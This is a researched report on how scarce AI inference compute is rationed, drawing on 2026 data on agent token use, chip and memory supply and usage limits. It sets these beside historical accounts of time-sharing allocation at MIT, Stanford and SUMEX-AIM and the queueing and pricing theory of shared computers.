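# Who Gets Scarce Inference Compute, and What Rationing Means for AI Oversight

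## What inference compute is and why it runs short

Inference compute is the computing power that runs a trained AI model. A developer first trains the model by adjusting billions of internal numbers (the weights) until it predicts text well. Training a leading model can occupy tens of thousands of specialised processors for weeks or months, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* Inference happens after training, and every question or task uses processors again. In 2026 demand for inference often exceeded what the available machines could supply, and AI companies limited who could use their models and how much.

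Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, told Scientific American that if ten times as many people use AI ten times as heavily, the provider needs close to a hundred times the compute. Customers also compete for compute with the developer's own staff. Heim cited reports that roughly 60 percent of compute went to research and development, so the amount left for customers depends on how the developer divides its compute as well as on how many chips it has.

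### Why agents use so much more than chats

Providers measure inference in tokens, which are chunks of text, often parts of words, that a model takes in or puts out. An ordinary request is fairly small. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, cites a large sample of real traffic in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). The average request in that sample had about 6,000 tokens of input and 800 of output.

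An agent is a model that works towards a goal over many steps, calling tools such as a file editor or a search function and acting on what they return. *FlowPlan* (2026), a paper on cutting the cost of coding agents, explains that after each step the software adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. An agent that adds 2,000 tokens in each of 50 rounds ends with a conversation of 100,000 tokens, but the model has taken in about 2.5 million tokens along the way. If the rounds are of similar size, doubling their number roughly quadruples the total input.

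*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured token use on 500 real software problems, with eight models and four runs per problem. On average, agentic coding used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code, and 3,500 times as many as a single-round reasoning task. Almost all of the extra tokens were input tokens. Only three of the 500 problems would take a professional more than four hours, so an agent that works for a whole day may well use more. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that agentic, reasoning and video tasks can likewise take hundreds or thousands of times as much electricity per query as simple text tasks.

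Providers lower the cost by caching, which means storing the results of processing earlier text and reusing them at a steep discount. The cached tokens still pass through the system, however, and in a case study of one model, Bai and colleagues found that cached input remained the largest expense in every phase of the work. They also found that consumption is hard to predict. The most expensive run of a problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest run of the same problem by the same model, and the models' forecasts of their own use correlated with actual use at 0.39 at best. Accuracy levelled off in the costlier runs, where agents tended to reopen and re-edit the same files, so more spending did not reliably buy better results. A provider therefore cannot tell from token counts alone how much useful work the tokens it allocates have produced.

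### How a machine serves a request

Serving a request takes two stages, prefill and decode. During prefill, the chips process all the input tokens at once and store intermediate results for each one in a working memory called the key-value cache. During decode, they write the output one token at a time, and for each token they must fetch the model's weights from memory and read the cache again. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) explains that calculation speed usually limits prefill, while in decode the arithmetic units mostly wait for data.

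Batching reduces the waste. Once the chips have fetched the weights, they can use them to produce the next token for hundreds of users in the same pass. Epoch AI worked through an example with Kimi K2.6, an openly available model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. The weights take up 500 gigabytes, and fetching them once takes about 0.87 milliseconds. For B users who each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000, the time to serve the whole batch, in milliseconds, is roughly

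max(869 + 0.5B, 1.5B)

where the left-hand term is the time for moving data and the right-hand term is the time for calculating. A batch of 100 users takes 919 milliseconds, which works out at about 109,000 output tokens a second for the rack. A batch of 870 takes 1.3 seconds, and the rack then produces about 667,000 tokens a second. So nearly nine times the users get six times the output from the same hardware. Past that point calculation becomes the limit, total output stops rising, and doubling the number of users only doubles everybody's wait. (These are ideal figures. When Epoch AI calibrated its full model against measured runs, the estimate for such a rack fell by more than a third.)

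Each conversation in the batch is a running copy, meaning one instance of a model working on its own task at a given moment. All the copies on the rack share one stored set of weights. The calculation and memory each copy needs limit how many can run, and both depend heavily on how long the conversation has become. With 25,000 tokens of input instead of 8,000, the batch size at which Epoch AI's rack reaches its maximum drops from about 870 to 130.

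The cache makes memory as important as processors. In the Kimi example, 8,000 tokens of input need about 280 megabytes of cache. At 128,000 tokens, a plausible length for a coding agent, the same arithmetic gives about 4.5 gigabytes, and some 110 such conversations hold as much data as the model itself. Kimi also compresses its cache more thoroughly than many models do. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that with long inputs the cache limits output speed more than the size of the model does, because the chips must re-read the cache for every token. *AlignedServe* (2026), on software for serving models, adds that a batch of hundreds of requests usually needs more memory than the chips carry.

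Hardware trends have made this worse. Ma and Patterson report that the calculating speed of Nvidia's chips, on one standard measure, rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while the speed of their memory rose 17-fold. A company with plenty of processors can therefore still lack the memory speed to serve more agents.

### Why supply is slow

Demand can jump within weeks. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told developers in May 2026 that the company had planned for tenfold growth, but its revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of 80-fold in the first quarter (Fortune, 2026). That rate is equivalent to roughly tripling in three months. Amodei blamed this growth for the company's "difficulties with compute".

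The supply chain cannot move that fast. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that developing a new chip technology, building the capacity and reaching full production now takes five to seven years. Adding capacity for an existing technology takes less time, though SemiWiki, a chip industry site, quotes Wei as allowing two to three years to build a factory and another one to two to ramp up production. In October 2026, TSMC announced one more factory in Tainan for a type of chip it already makes. Zhang Yaqi (2026) reported in *TSMC Earnings Call* that volume production there should begin in the first half of 2028.

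Memory is a separate bottleneck. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) explains that the fast memory in AI chips needs three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and inventories fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. A new factory takes around two years to start operating, so the IEA expects the shortage to last at least until late 2027.

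Then the chips need a building and electricity. Building and reserving a data centre takes one to two years, as Fortune (2026) reported in February. The IEA puts the wait for transformers at two to three years and for gas turbines at around five, and in many places a connection to the grid can take five to ten. Companies can pursue several of these at once, but a site can't open until everything it needs is in place.

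Some of the shortage is deliberate, because building too much is far more dangerous for a supplier than building too little, and customers bear the consequences when it builds too little. Amodei said in February that if Anthropic bought a trillion dollars of compute a year and revenue came to "even $800 billion", nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Anthropic therefore orders less than its hoped-for growth would require and accepts the risk of turning demand away. Heim described the same caution among chipmakers, since a partly idle factory can ruin its owner.

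The gap looks unlikely to close soon. Park Ji-eun (2026), in *TSMC: "No Sign at All of Slowing Semiconductor Demand"*, reported in October that TSMC expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, even after checking its customers' finances and power supply. Epoch AI estimates that world inference capacity grows about 3.4-fold a year, while its proxies for demand grow roughly tenfold. Epoch AI acknowledges that these proxies are weak, since a raw token count mixes small models with large ones. Efficiency gains also let small models do work that used to need large ones, so the shortage may mainly affect the largest models and the longest tasks.

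### Ways of rationing

Rationing means deciding who gets a good, and how much of it, when demand at the going price exceeds supply. An inference provider can do this in six ways, which differ mainly in who goes without.

A provider that is short of compute can raise the price until enough customers cut back. With flexible pricing, the price rises and falls with demand. Capacity then goes to whoever will pay most, which favours rich users as well as urgent uses. The provider can instead leave the price alone and let a queue form, which harms people whose work cannot wait. It can also give each customer a quota, which AI companies call a usage limit and which mainly restricts the heaviest users. It can sort users or jobs into priority classes, in which case the lowest class may wait a long time when the system is busy. In a gated release, the developer offers a model only to chosen organisations,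 and nobody else can get it at any price. The provider can also lower quality for everyone, with slower output, less "thinking" before an answer, or a smaller model. Everyone is still served, and users may not notice the drop in quality.

Requests to language models are queued and ranked even where no company has announced it. *Beyond Binary Priorities* (2026), a paper on scheduling these requests, describes a choice that serving software makes constantly. The software can admit new requests promptly, which slows the answers already under way, or it can protect those answers by making new requests wait.

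Heim told Scientific American that companies prefer usage limits for now, so that everybody gets some of the product, though Heim expects them to raise prices eventually. Subscriptions also give companies a reason to set limits. A heavy user of an ordinary internet service costs the company little more than a light one, but ten times the use of an AI model costs about ten times as much, and a flat monthly fee cannot cover that without a cap.

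### The shared computers of the 1960s and 1970s

Computer centres met a similar problem two generations earlier. A mainframe was a large, expensive computer that a university or company bought once and shared among many users. Time-sharing ran many users' jobs on one mainframe in short turns, so that each user seemed to have the machine alone. The computer designer Gordon Bell explained in *Fundamentals of Time Shared Computers* (1968) that this could work because people at their terminals are active only a small fraction of the time, so the machine can serve one person while another types or reads. Time-sharing gave users a level of service that had previously required owning a computer.

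The parallel with AI is close administratively, because one costly machine again serves many people and somebody has to set the rules. It is looser technically. Batching serves users in the same pass instead of in turns. An agent also leaves less idle time for others to use, because it pauses only while its tools run, whereas a person stops to think about what to type next.

### What is at stake, and what could settle it

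Scarcity of inference compute affects who can use capable models and on what terms. It gives power to the companies that hold the compute, because they can favour some customers over others or keep their best models for internal deployment, meaning use in their own work. It also limits how many copies of a model can run at once, and so how much work AI systems can do, wanted or unwanted. Finally, it affects monitoring, because a common way to check an agent is to have another model read what it does, and this monitoring overhead uses inference compute that could go to paid work.

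No single kind of evidence covers all four. The archives of computer centres record which rules administrators tried and how users reacted over many years, but the jobs on those machines could not act on their own. The theory of prices and queues can show what a rule does under stated assumptions, but not whether an AI company meets them. The limits that companies imposed in 2025 and 2026 are direct evidence about access, but a published limit seldom reveals who lost out or why the company chose it. Estimates of capacity convert a number of chips into a number of running copies, but they are very uncertain. Epoch AI's figure for world output varies 40-fold with the length of the requests alone. Studies of market power can show who depends on whom, but they don't establish whether a company would use that leverage. Measurements of monitoring show what resources oversight uses under test conditions.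 Assessments of regulation address whether governments and outside evaluators could obtain the compute and access they would need to check for themselves.

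## How computer centres shared out machine time in the 1960s and 1970s

A university that bought a mainframe in the 1960s paid most of the cost up front. An extra hour of use then cost the computer centre very little, but in busy periods it left less time for other users, so the centre needed a rule for dividing the time. *Resourse Allocation and Pricing Principles for a University Computer Centre*, a 1968 working paper, distinguished three kinds of budget: time allocations, pseudo-dollars and real dollars.

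Under a time allocation, the centre gives each user or department a set number of hours on the machine. Pseudo-dollars are an internal currency that an organisation issues to its users, who can spend it only on computer time. They let the centre charge more for a busy afternoon than for a quiet night, which a plain allotment of hours can't do. A real-dollar budget is money that the user could have spent on something else, such as an assistant or time on another computer. The choice among the three matters most to users without funding. A student without a grant can get hours or pseudo-dollars if an administrator thinks the work deserves them, but under real-dollar budgets the student needs a sponsor with cash.

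The working paper then listed pricing methods, including a single price for processor time, variable prices, several queues, a market and random scheduling. It compared combinations of budget and price against a set of criteria. It also stated the centre's objectives as the university, the government, the typical user and the centre itself would each see them. These objectives can easily conflict. For example, a centre that has to justify its budget wants its machine fully used, while a user at a terminal would much rather have the machine to themselves.

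Allotting hours was the simplest method to run, though someone still had to decide who got them. *Proposal for resource allocation and accounting system* (VanVleck, 1965) described two arrangements at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). At Project MAC, a large research project on time-sharing, 18 group leaders each filled in a file of allotments, and a program merged those files into the central account file. At the university's computation centre, one person made all the allocations. A group leader knows which of the group's projects is urgent but has little reason to give up hours to another group. A central allocator can move hours between groups but has to judge research without knowing it closely.

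A centre could also split each allotment by shift to spread out use, giving a user, for example, one hour in the working day and two at the weekend. But a user who has run out of weekday time may stop work and leave the weekend hours unused. To keep the machine from standing idle, the centre then has to allot more hours than it has, and it can't provide them all if everyone uses their full share.

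### Turning people away or slowing everyone down

Monthly allotments of hours on a time-shared machine did not prevent too many people from logging in at once. Bell described two extreme ways to handle this. With "denied access", the system admits a fixed number of users, and the centre can tell them in advance what response time to expect, or at least the worst case. With "degraded service", the system admits more users, and each person's service shrinks at least in proportion to the number who are active. If 40 people want to use a machine that can comfortably serve 20, denied access gives 20 of them normal service and keeps the other 20 out, while degraded service admits all 40 and makes everyone wait at least twice as long.

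Denying access hurts people who arrive late, however urgent their work, and rewards those who log in early and stay logged in. Degraded service harms small tasks less than large ones. Doubling a one-second pause in a text editor is a nuisance, but doubling a two-hour calculation can use up a researcher's afternoon.

A program called the scheduler applied the centre's preferred approach from moment to moment. Bell called the scheduling method "a most subjective system component" and suggested writing it in a form that was easy to change. Schedulers usually chose the next job based partly on how much time each user had already had and how much memory the job occupied. The operating system therefore kept, for every user, an identity, project numbers, the time allotted and the time used. Because the software needed much of this information to divide the time, centres could learn who was using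 the machine without building a separate system. The usage figures didn't show who had been denied access, however, because a person who can't log in uses no processor time.

Some designers stated the value judgement openly. Mullen and Casey (1975), in *Priority Scheduler*, proposed new scheduling software for Multics, a time-sharing system that began at MIT. They wanted the machine to complete more of the work that an administrator "deemed most valuable", rather than more work in total, and to give administrators finer control over how much processor time each group of users received.

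### Currencies that return to the user

In *A futures market in computer time* (1968), Ivan Sutherland, then at Harvard, described an auction meant to let users of the university's PDP-1, a small computer, settle among themselves who got which hours. Each user had an allowance of a made-up currency called the yen, and people on more important projects got more. Users bid yen for blocks of machine time in the near future. A higher bid displaced a lower one, and the person who lost could bid the same yen on another hour. The winner could not spend those yen again until the reserved time had passed.

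Because a person's yen came back after every session, an allowance limited how much time they could hold in advance but not how much they used over a month. The auction therefore avoided the swings in use that monthly allotments often produced. When an allotment lapses on the last day of the month, people hurry to use what they have left, and those who ran out earlier stay away until the new month begins.

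The auction set the price of an hour, but whoever issued the yen had already decided which users mattered most by setting their allowances. A user with a small allowance could still get on the machine, mostly at hours that nobody else wanted. Users who couldn't predict when their work would be ready were at a disadvantage whatever their allowance. An overseer would also learn a little more from a list of winning bids than from a list of hours, because the bids show how much of a limited allowance each person gave up for a particular slot.

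The Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory also used a returning currency, but with fixed prices instead of bids. *Another Computer Reservation Procedure* (Earnest, 1970), a memo to the lab's users, set out the rules. "Whams" bought hours at a display terminal and "bams" bought processor time. A person who worked full time on AI had 8 whams and 200 bams, and a half-time person had half as much. In an emergency, the lab could make somebody a "panic user" for a short period, with double the full-time allowance. Users could not convert one currency into the other or give either to a friend.

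The price of a reservation in bams was

price = S × B × T

where S is the percentage of the processor reserved, T is the number of hours, and B is a rate that depended on the time of day. On weekdays B was 1 overnight, 2 in the morning and evening, and 3 in the afternoon. Three hours at 20 percent on a weekday afternoon therefore cost 180 bams, nearly the whole of a full-time allowance. Overnight, the same allowance bought 65 percent of the machine for three hours. Once the user had used the reserved time, the 180 bams were available again, so the same person could do this every afternoon of the week. What the person could not do was book two such afternoons ahead. The system let users reserve no more than 80 percent of the processor in total, so four people with 20 percent each filled an afternoon.

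The scheduler aimed to give a running program less of the processor than its user had reserved, to account for the memory the program took from others. The target was S − C/5 percent, where S was the percentage reserved and C was the program's size in thousands of words of memory. A 50,000-word program with a 20 percent reservation would thus get 10 percent, and for a 100,000-word program with the same reservation the formula gives zero. However, Earnest did say that users with reservations were supposed to fare at least as well as those without.

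Anyone doing interactive work such as editing went first, with or without a reservation. A user who was neither interactive nor reserved was a "scavenger" and got some of what was left, which Earnest warned "may be pitifully little". The system identified interactive users by their keyboard activity, so someone who started a long search while editing a file might be misclassified as a scavenger and wait forever.

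Enforcement was the weak point. Users pencilled their reservations on a paper sheet, then typed a command to tell the scheduler what level of service they had bought. The sheet was not yet in the computer, so a user could type in a higher level than it showed. Earnest added each person's declared level to the list of current users, which anybody could call up, so everyone who had lost out to a cheat could see the evidence. Earnest also encouraged users to "publicly denounce outlaws" and jokingly promised "immoral persuasion" for those who didn't reform.

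In *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* (2005), Shneidman, Ng and colleagues reviewed how internal currencies fail. Heavy users run out and starve. Others hoard their units or leave with them, which reduces the amount in circulation. New users arrive with fresh credit, which causes inflation. A currency that returns to users after they spend it handles starvation and hoarding fairly well, because users are never broke for long and gain nothing by saving. It does not prevent inflation. Each new full-time member of the Stanford lab brought another 200 bams, but the lab still had only 80 percent of a processor to sell in the afternoon. Shneidman and colleagues think research on pricing computer time faded quickly after the 1960s because the schemes were complicated for what they delivered, and because most people sharing a machine under a single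 owner cooperated anyway.

### A shared computer for AI in medicine

SUMEX, the Stanford University Medical Experimental Computer, is unusually well documented. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for the machine, which served researchers writing AI programs for medicine, such as MYCIN, which advised doctors on treating infections. Some users worked at Stanford. Others, known as the AIM community (for "artificial intelligence in medicine"), worked at universities around the country and connected over early computer networks.

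The NIH, as funder, wanted a say in who used the SUMEX machine. Baker (1973), writing for the NIH branch that funded shared equipment, sent Stanford a draft plan that gave half the machine to Stanford and half to the national community. A Stanford committee would divide Stanford's half. The NIH branch would set the initial allocation and schedule for the whole machine, advised by an executive committee made up of an NIH representative, a computer scientist and Joshua Lederberg, the Stanford geneticist who led the project. On another page of the draft, the executive committee itself divides the machine between Stanford and everyone else, so it was still a little unclear who had the final say. SUMEX would send the NIH monthly figures on how much the national community had used.

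Baker's plan also required newcomers to write a prospectus, which a coordinating group would review for scientific merit, relevance to the programme and added load on the machine. The executive committee would then decide whom to admit, and NIH would tell applicants the result. In effect, this was a grant application for computer time. It suited people who could describe their research well to a panel and wait for an answer.

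Seven months later, in *Allocation of SUMEX Computer Resources* (1974), Elliott Levinthal, a Stanford colleague, proposed three priority classes for day-to-day use of the machine. The top class would hold the main projects of the users most central to SUMEX's goals, and it would start out small enough that these projects alone could never overload the machine. The second would hold the projects of less central users and the side projects of the central ones. The third would hold everything else. Each project was ranked separately, so the same researcher might be in the top class for one project and the third class for another.

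Top-class projects could log in at any time. The other classes could log in only when the load was below a set maximum, the second class before the third. This denied access to the lower classes at busy times and protected the top class from degraded service. Levinthal saw that people in the lower classes would need to plan, so the system would show any user graphs of how busy each class had been at each hour of the day and on each day of the week. The graphs would show what had been available as well as what people had used. Users could then find the quiet hours without negotiating with each other or predicting everyone's demand.

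Levinthal wanted the same ranking to apply to the staff who maintained the system. They would always have improvements to make to the programming languages and other features, many of them pleasant to have but a distraction from medical research. Putting that work in the second or third class would limit it.

The memo offered all this as an alternative to a currency, because of what had happened on ACME, an earlier computer at Stanford's medical school. ACME's users had budgets of what Levinthal called "funny money", but the staff were reluctant to cut off people who ran out or whose expected grants failed to arrive. An internal currency limits use only if someone is willing to refuse service when the balance reaches zero. The problem shrank when the money came from the university's provost, who was more remote from the users, but the centre still had trouble collecting overdrafts. Levinthal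 conceded that delay is "a deadly form of denial" but noted that it is easy to administer. When jobs wait in a queue, nobody has to tell a colleague to stop.

Levinthal explained well why a budget can fail, but did so in a short passage while arguing for a different scheme. The passage gave no figures for how many ACME users had overspent or by how much, and it left out the users' side. The staff may have been right to let some of the overspenders keep using the machine, since a researcher whose grant was late may have had work worth finishing.

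### What SUMEX adopted

SUMEX ended up dividing the machine by shares instead of ranks. According to its 1974–75 report, NIH approved a split that entitled Stanford projects and the national community to 40 percent of processor time each. The remaining 20 percent was for developing the system itself, work that Levinthal had wanted to hold back. The people who run a shared computer also use it, and they are well placed to argue that their own work benefits everyone.

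Other parts of the memo were closer to later practice. By November 1974, users charged their time to project accounts, much as Levinthal had suggested. SUMEX (1974) listed nine of these accounts in a notice and relied on "good user judgement" to put the work under the right one.

For the first two years, the 40–40–20 split was mostly not enforced. Lederberg (1976) described the scheduler then in use as basically laissez-faire and planned to replace it with a "pie-slice" scheduler, which would guarantee each community a minimum level of service however active the others were and reassign any unused part of a share. In the meantime, the staff relied on persuasion. They asked programmers to work at night, moved their own routine work to the evening and set up a way to run long jobs unattended. These measures made better use of the machine at night but did little to reduce the midday load, because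 new work replaced the old work as fast as it moved.

By 1979 SUMEX had two controls, described in SUMEX-AIM's annual report for 1978–79. The first was a "soft" percentage of processor time. The scheduler ran highly interactive tasks such as text editing first, regardless of whose they were. When none was waiting, it chose among heavier jobs by how much of its allotted time each had already used in the current 100-second cycle. The percentages guided this choice but did not reserve time, so time allotted to an absent user was not wasted.

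The second control applied at peak times. The system calculated how many active jobs it could run with a tolerable response time and gave each project its share of those slots. If a project had more people working than slots, the system prompted some of them to pause for 20 minutes so that the rest could make progress. They took turns pausing unless the project had specified whose work had priority. This was a form of denied access, one of Bell's two extremes, but it lasted only 20 minutes at a time and affected people already working instead of people trying to get onto the system.

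Asking users to slow down during an overload had a loophole. If the system asked several users at once and one ignored the request, the others reduced the load, the overload control switched off, and the user who refused never had to slow down. The staff closed the loophole by checking whether each job was using less processor time during its grace period. If it was not, the system cut the grace period short and stopped that job before the other users' cooperation ended the overload. At first, the staff also disconnected jobs that did not slow down, or even logged them out, which could destroy hours of work. Later, the system instead froze these jobs for up to 97.5 percent of the time.

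SUMEX-AIM judged that the system had worked "quite well", and usage figures give this some support. The average number of jobs competing for the processors at peak times held steady at between 5.5 and 6 while total processor use kept rising, as would be expected if people had moved some of their work to quieter hours. The executive committee set the percentages, so by then the ambiguity in Baker's draft had been resolved in the committee's favour, at least in practice. The committee's members knew the work they were judging and had something to gain from the result. One member in 1976 was Saul Amarel of Rutgers, whose own group used the machine.

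### Who went without

The researchers who wrote programs for SUMEX could adapt to almost any of these rules by working at night, but the doctors it needed to try out the programs could not. Lederberg reported in 1976 that the machine became "unworkably sluggish" when more than four or five jobs competed for it, and that jobs of a few minutes then took tens of minutes. The staff added a second processor, but three years later the machine was still saturated during the day. SUMEX-AIM reported that perhaps the most significant effect of the slow response was to discourage medical collaborators, who could not arrange their schedules around the computer. This had delayed wider testing of several of the more mature programs, including MYCIN and the diagnostic program INTERNIST.

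Although no rule singled out the doctors, they lost out because they were the people least able to wait or come back later. The new scheduler did let staff give a demonstration the highest priority if somebody had arranged it in advance.

Distance was another handicap. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby's group, which used SUMEX over a network, complained that line delays put remote users at a substantial disadvantage in competing for the machine, and asked for a larger share to compensate. Lederberg answered that a larger share of the processor would not fix a slow line. At worst, a character took nearly three seconds to travel one way between New York and Stanford, and each letter a user typed had to reach California and come back before it appeared on the screen. The same share of the processor was therefore worth less to someone in New York than to someone at Stanford. The national community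 used less than its share year after year, so SUMEX-AIM placed no load limits on it.

Harry Pople, who was building the program that became INTERNIST at the University of Pittsburgh, wrote to ask for time on SUMEX as a remote user. In a reply for SUMEX-AIM (1974), Lederberg told him to plan for about half an hour of processor time a day during busy hours, with more at quiet times if the machine had it to spare. Only one person in Pople's group could ordinarily run a large job during busy hours. The advisers estimated from their own experience that half an hour of processor time was enough for one person to work at a terminal for eight to ten hours. But Pople expected to need four to five hours of processor time a day by 1976, and Lederberg did not think this would be physically possible without a much bigger machine. Lederberg also warned that large-scale testing might not fit SUMEX's mission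 of research and development. Those involved therefore had reason to expect the slow daytime service that hampered the testing of INTERNIST in the late 1970s.

### What the usage records told the funder

SUMEX gave NIH, which funded it, a good deal of information about how the machine was used. It kept detailed statistics from August 1974, and its annual report compared each community's monthly processor time and file space with its entitlement. The report also listed each project's average monthly processor hours, terminal hours and storage, next to the grant that paid for the project's other costs. From early 1975 the system recorded its load every 20 minutes. An NIH official could have seen from these figures whether Stanford was taking more than its 40 percent and which projects had barely used the machine. The staff needed most of the figures anyway to manage the load, so producing them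 took little extra work.

The accounting statistics showed much less about people who had gone without. Lederberg remarked in a letter to Pople that, by those statistics, the Pittsburgh group was comfortably within its limits. Anyone who saw only the statistics would have concluded that Pittsburgh had enough, but the group's own forecast was eight to ten times the daytime ration. That forecast survives because Pople put it in a letter and somebody kept the reply. A doctor who tried MYCIN one afternoon, gave up after ten minutes and never came back would appear in the usage tables as a few seconds of processor time, and researchers who heard that the machine was full and never applied do not appear at all.

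Monthly averages also hid how heavy the load could get. Averaged over the weekdays of April 1975, the load peaked at 3.7 jobs, which looks bearable, but on one Monday in May it reached 7.7, and over a minute or two it could approach 10. SUMEX acknowledged in the report that a monthly average smoothed out the peaks that shaped how users felt about the system. It used the same data to argue for a faster processor. The argument was probably sound, given what users were saying, but NIH was reading figures that SUMEX had collected and selected to support its own request for more equipment.

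The records were also useful only if they named the right person. Lederberg (1975), in *Principles of privilege of access to SUMEX-AIM*, discouraged users from lending their passwords, because work done on a borrowed password was recorded under the wrong name and could not be accounted for later. Friends and prospective users were to ask him for a trial account instead, and he had so far refused nobody with a legitimate reason. He also asked that every use be justifiable to a hostile critic, since taxpayers were paying. He allowed games as a way to introduce young people to computing, as long as they ran at a priority too low to take time from anyone else.

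NIH could not have checked most of this from a table of processor hours, which would not show whether a program was diagnosing a patient or playing chess. SUMEX could have charged fees and audited the bills, but Lederberg thought this cumbersome and preferred to rely on what the note calls "vigilant conscience". That was a reasonable risk, since a few dozen people were logged in at the busiest times and most were working on projects that a committee had reviewed. Lederberg also appealed to users' self-interest by pointing out that abuses by a few people elsewhere had led to "irksome restrictions" on everybody.

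## What the theory of prices and queues says about a shared machine

SUMEX's staff adjusted their rules as users found ways around them. Meanwhile, economists and operations researchers tried to work out a good rule for any busy computer, and most of their answers depend on how much users lose by waiting.

### Short turns and long jobs

Greenberger (1965), in *The Priority Problem*, pointed out that even "first come, first served" is a priority rule, since it favours whoever has waited longest. An administrator may also want a short average wait, or quick service for urgent work, and these aims usually conflict. Greenberger compared them by giving each job a cost per hour of delay. If that cost stays constant as the job waits, the machine should next run the job with the highest c/t, where c is the cost of an hour's delay and t is the number of hours the job will take. A job that costs $60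 an hour to delay and takes two hours scores 30. One that costs $40 an hour to delay and takes one hour scores 40, so it should go first. The $60 job then waits one hour, at a cost of $60. In the reverse order, the $40 job would wait two hours, at a cost of $80. If every job costs the same per hour to delay, the rule becomes "shortest job first".

But nobody knows t beforehand, and Greenberger expected users to underestimate it. Time-sharing systems avoided the need to know it by using round-robin scheduling, in which a job that hasn't finished when its turn ends goes to the back of the queue. Suppose half of all jobs need 1 second and half need 10. A short job that arrives just behind a long one then waits about 1 second instead of 10, plus the time the machine takes to switch jobs. If every job needs 10 seconds, however, cutting the work into turns only adds delay.

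In another of Greenberger's examples, four jobs arrive in quick succession and need 4, 2, 3 and 1 turns. The table shows when each one finishes, ignoring switching time.

| Rule | 4-turn job | 2-turn job | 3-turn job | 1-turn job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 4 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 29 |
| Shortest job first | 10 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 20 |
| Round robin | 10 | 6 | 9 | 4 | 29 |

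Round robin doesn't change the total. It finishes the shortest job sooner and delays the longest, without advance information about which is which.

Switching also takes time. If the average job needs m seconds, each turn lasts at most Q seconds and each switch costs V seconds, the average job occupies the machine for

m + V / (1 − e^(−Q/m))

seconds. Greenberger used measurements from MIT, where m was 0.88 seconds. If a switch takes 0.1 seconds, turns of 2 seconds raise the average to 0.99 seconds, while turns of 0.2 seconds raise it to 1.37, and the machine completes 28 percent fewer jobs. Greenberger concluded that turns should err on the long side unless switching costs almost nothing.

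Greenberger was less sure that short jobs should be favoured. A researcher might run a series of long statistical calculations and need each result before planning the next, while a casual user makes a small edit every 15 minutes. Round robin helps the casual user. One remedy was to let the researcher pay more for faster service.

### What a price is for

*Microeconomics and the Market for Computer Services* (Cotton, 1973) surveyed a dispute over why computer centres charged for time. Singer, Kanter and Moore insisted in 1968 that prices are "a rationing device, not a mechanism for recovering cost". Paul Oliver argued the other side in 1971: "Someone has to pay for the center." Norman Nielsen had observed in 1970 that there is no such thing as "no allocation". If a centre charges nothing and sets no quotas, its queue still allocates time to the people who lose least by waiting.

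A single price often can't both recover a machine's costs and allocate its time well. Smidt (1968), in *Flexible Pricing of Computer Services*, explained what goes wrong when a university centre divides its costs by its hours of use and charges the average. Suppose a machine costs $60,000 a month and can supply 600 hours. At first users want only 200 hours, so the centre charges $300 an hour. A researcher whose work is worth $150 an hour stays away, although the machine is idle two-thirds of the time and would cost almost nothing extra to run. If the charge also drives off a quarter of the existing use, the next month's average rises to $400. Some years later the centre sells all 600 hours and the charge is down to $100. Work worth $110 an hour now gets onto a full machine, where it may delay work worth $400 an hour.

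Smidt proposed flexible pricing in which the charge also depended on how quickly the user wanted the results. US government rules made this hard. Sharpe (1969), in *The Economics of Computers*, reported that contractors who billed the government for their costs generally had to make their average price over a year equal their average cost. He expected this to leave machines underused when they were new and to force centres to ration in other, probably worse, ways when the machines filled up. Some federal agencies and university managers favoured averaging over about five years instead, and Cotton also thought a longer period could reconcile the two purposes. Sharpe considered this only a partial remedy, because the right price need not equal average cost over any period.

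One reason is that capacity comes in large pieces. In Sharpe's example, demand grows steadily and a centre can add storage only one unit at a time. With the demand curve Sharpe assumed, a second unit becomes worth buying when the price that just fills the first has risen to 21 percent above average cost. After the centre installs it, the price must drop to about 15 percent below average cost to fill both units. A price above cost may therefore mean only that the next expansion is not yet worthwhile.

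### What one more job costs everyone else

A simple queue shows how large a congestion charge should be. Suppose one machine can complete μ jobs an hour on average, and λ jobs arrive each hour on average. If the gaps between arrivals and the lengths of jobs both follow exponential distributions, the average time from a job's arrival to its completion is 1/(μ − λ) hours.

Let μ be 100, so that a job takes 36 seconds on an empty machine. For four levels of demand, the next table gives the average time in the system, the delay that an extra job imposes on others, and the cost of that delay if a user's time is worth $50 an hour.

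| Jobs arriving per hour | Average time in system | Delay to others from an extra job | Cost of that delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.2 minutes | 0.02 hours | $1 |
| 90 | 6 minutes | 0.9 hours | $45 |
| 95 | 12 minutes | 3.8 hours | $190 |
| 99 | 60 minutes | 99 hours | $4,950 |

The third column is λ/(μ − λ)². Each job added to the hourly flow lengthens every other job's time by 1/(μ − λ)² hours, and λ jobs an hour suffer the increase. (This is the rate for a very small addition. A whole extra job an hour, from 90 to 91, adds 1 hour of delay to the others instead of 0.9.)

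Mendelson (1985), in *Pricing Computer Services*, proved that the price that maximises the machine's net value to the organisation equals the cost of the delay an extra job imposes on others. At 90 jobs an hour, that price is $45. The user also loses $5 by waiting 6 minutes, but the price shouldn't include this because the user already bears it. The charge and the wait together cost the user $50, so people whose jobs are worth less than that won't submit them. If more than 90 jobs an hour still arrive at a charge of $45, the charge is too low.

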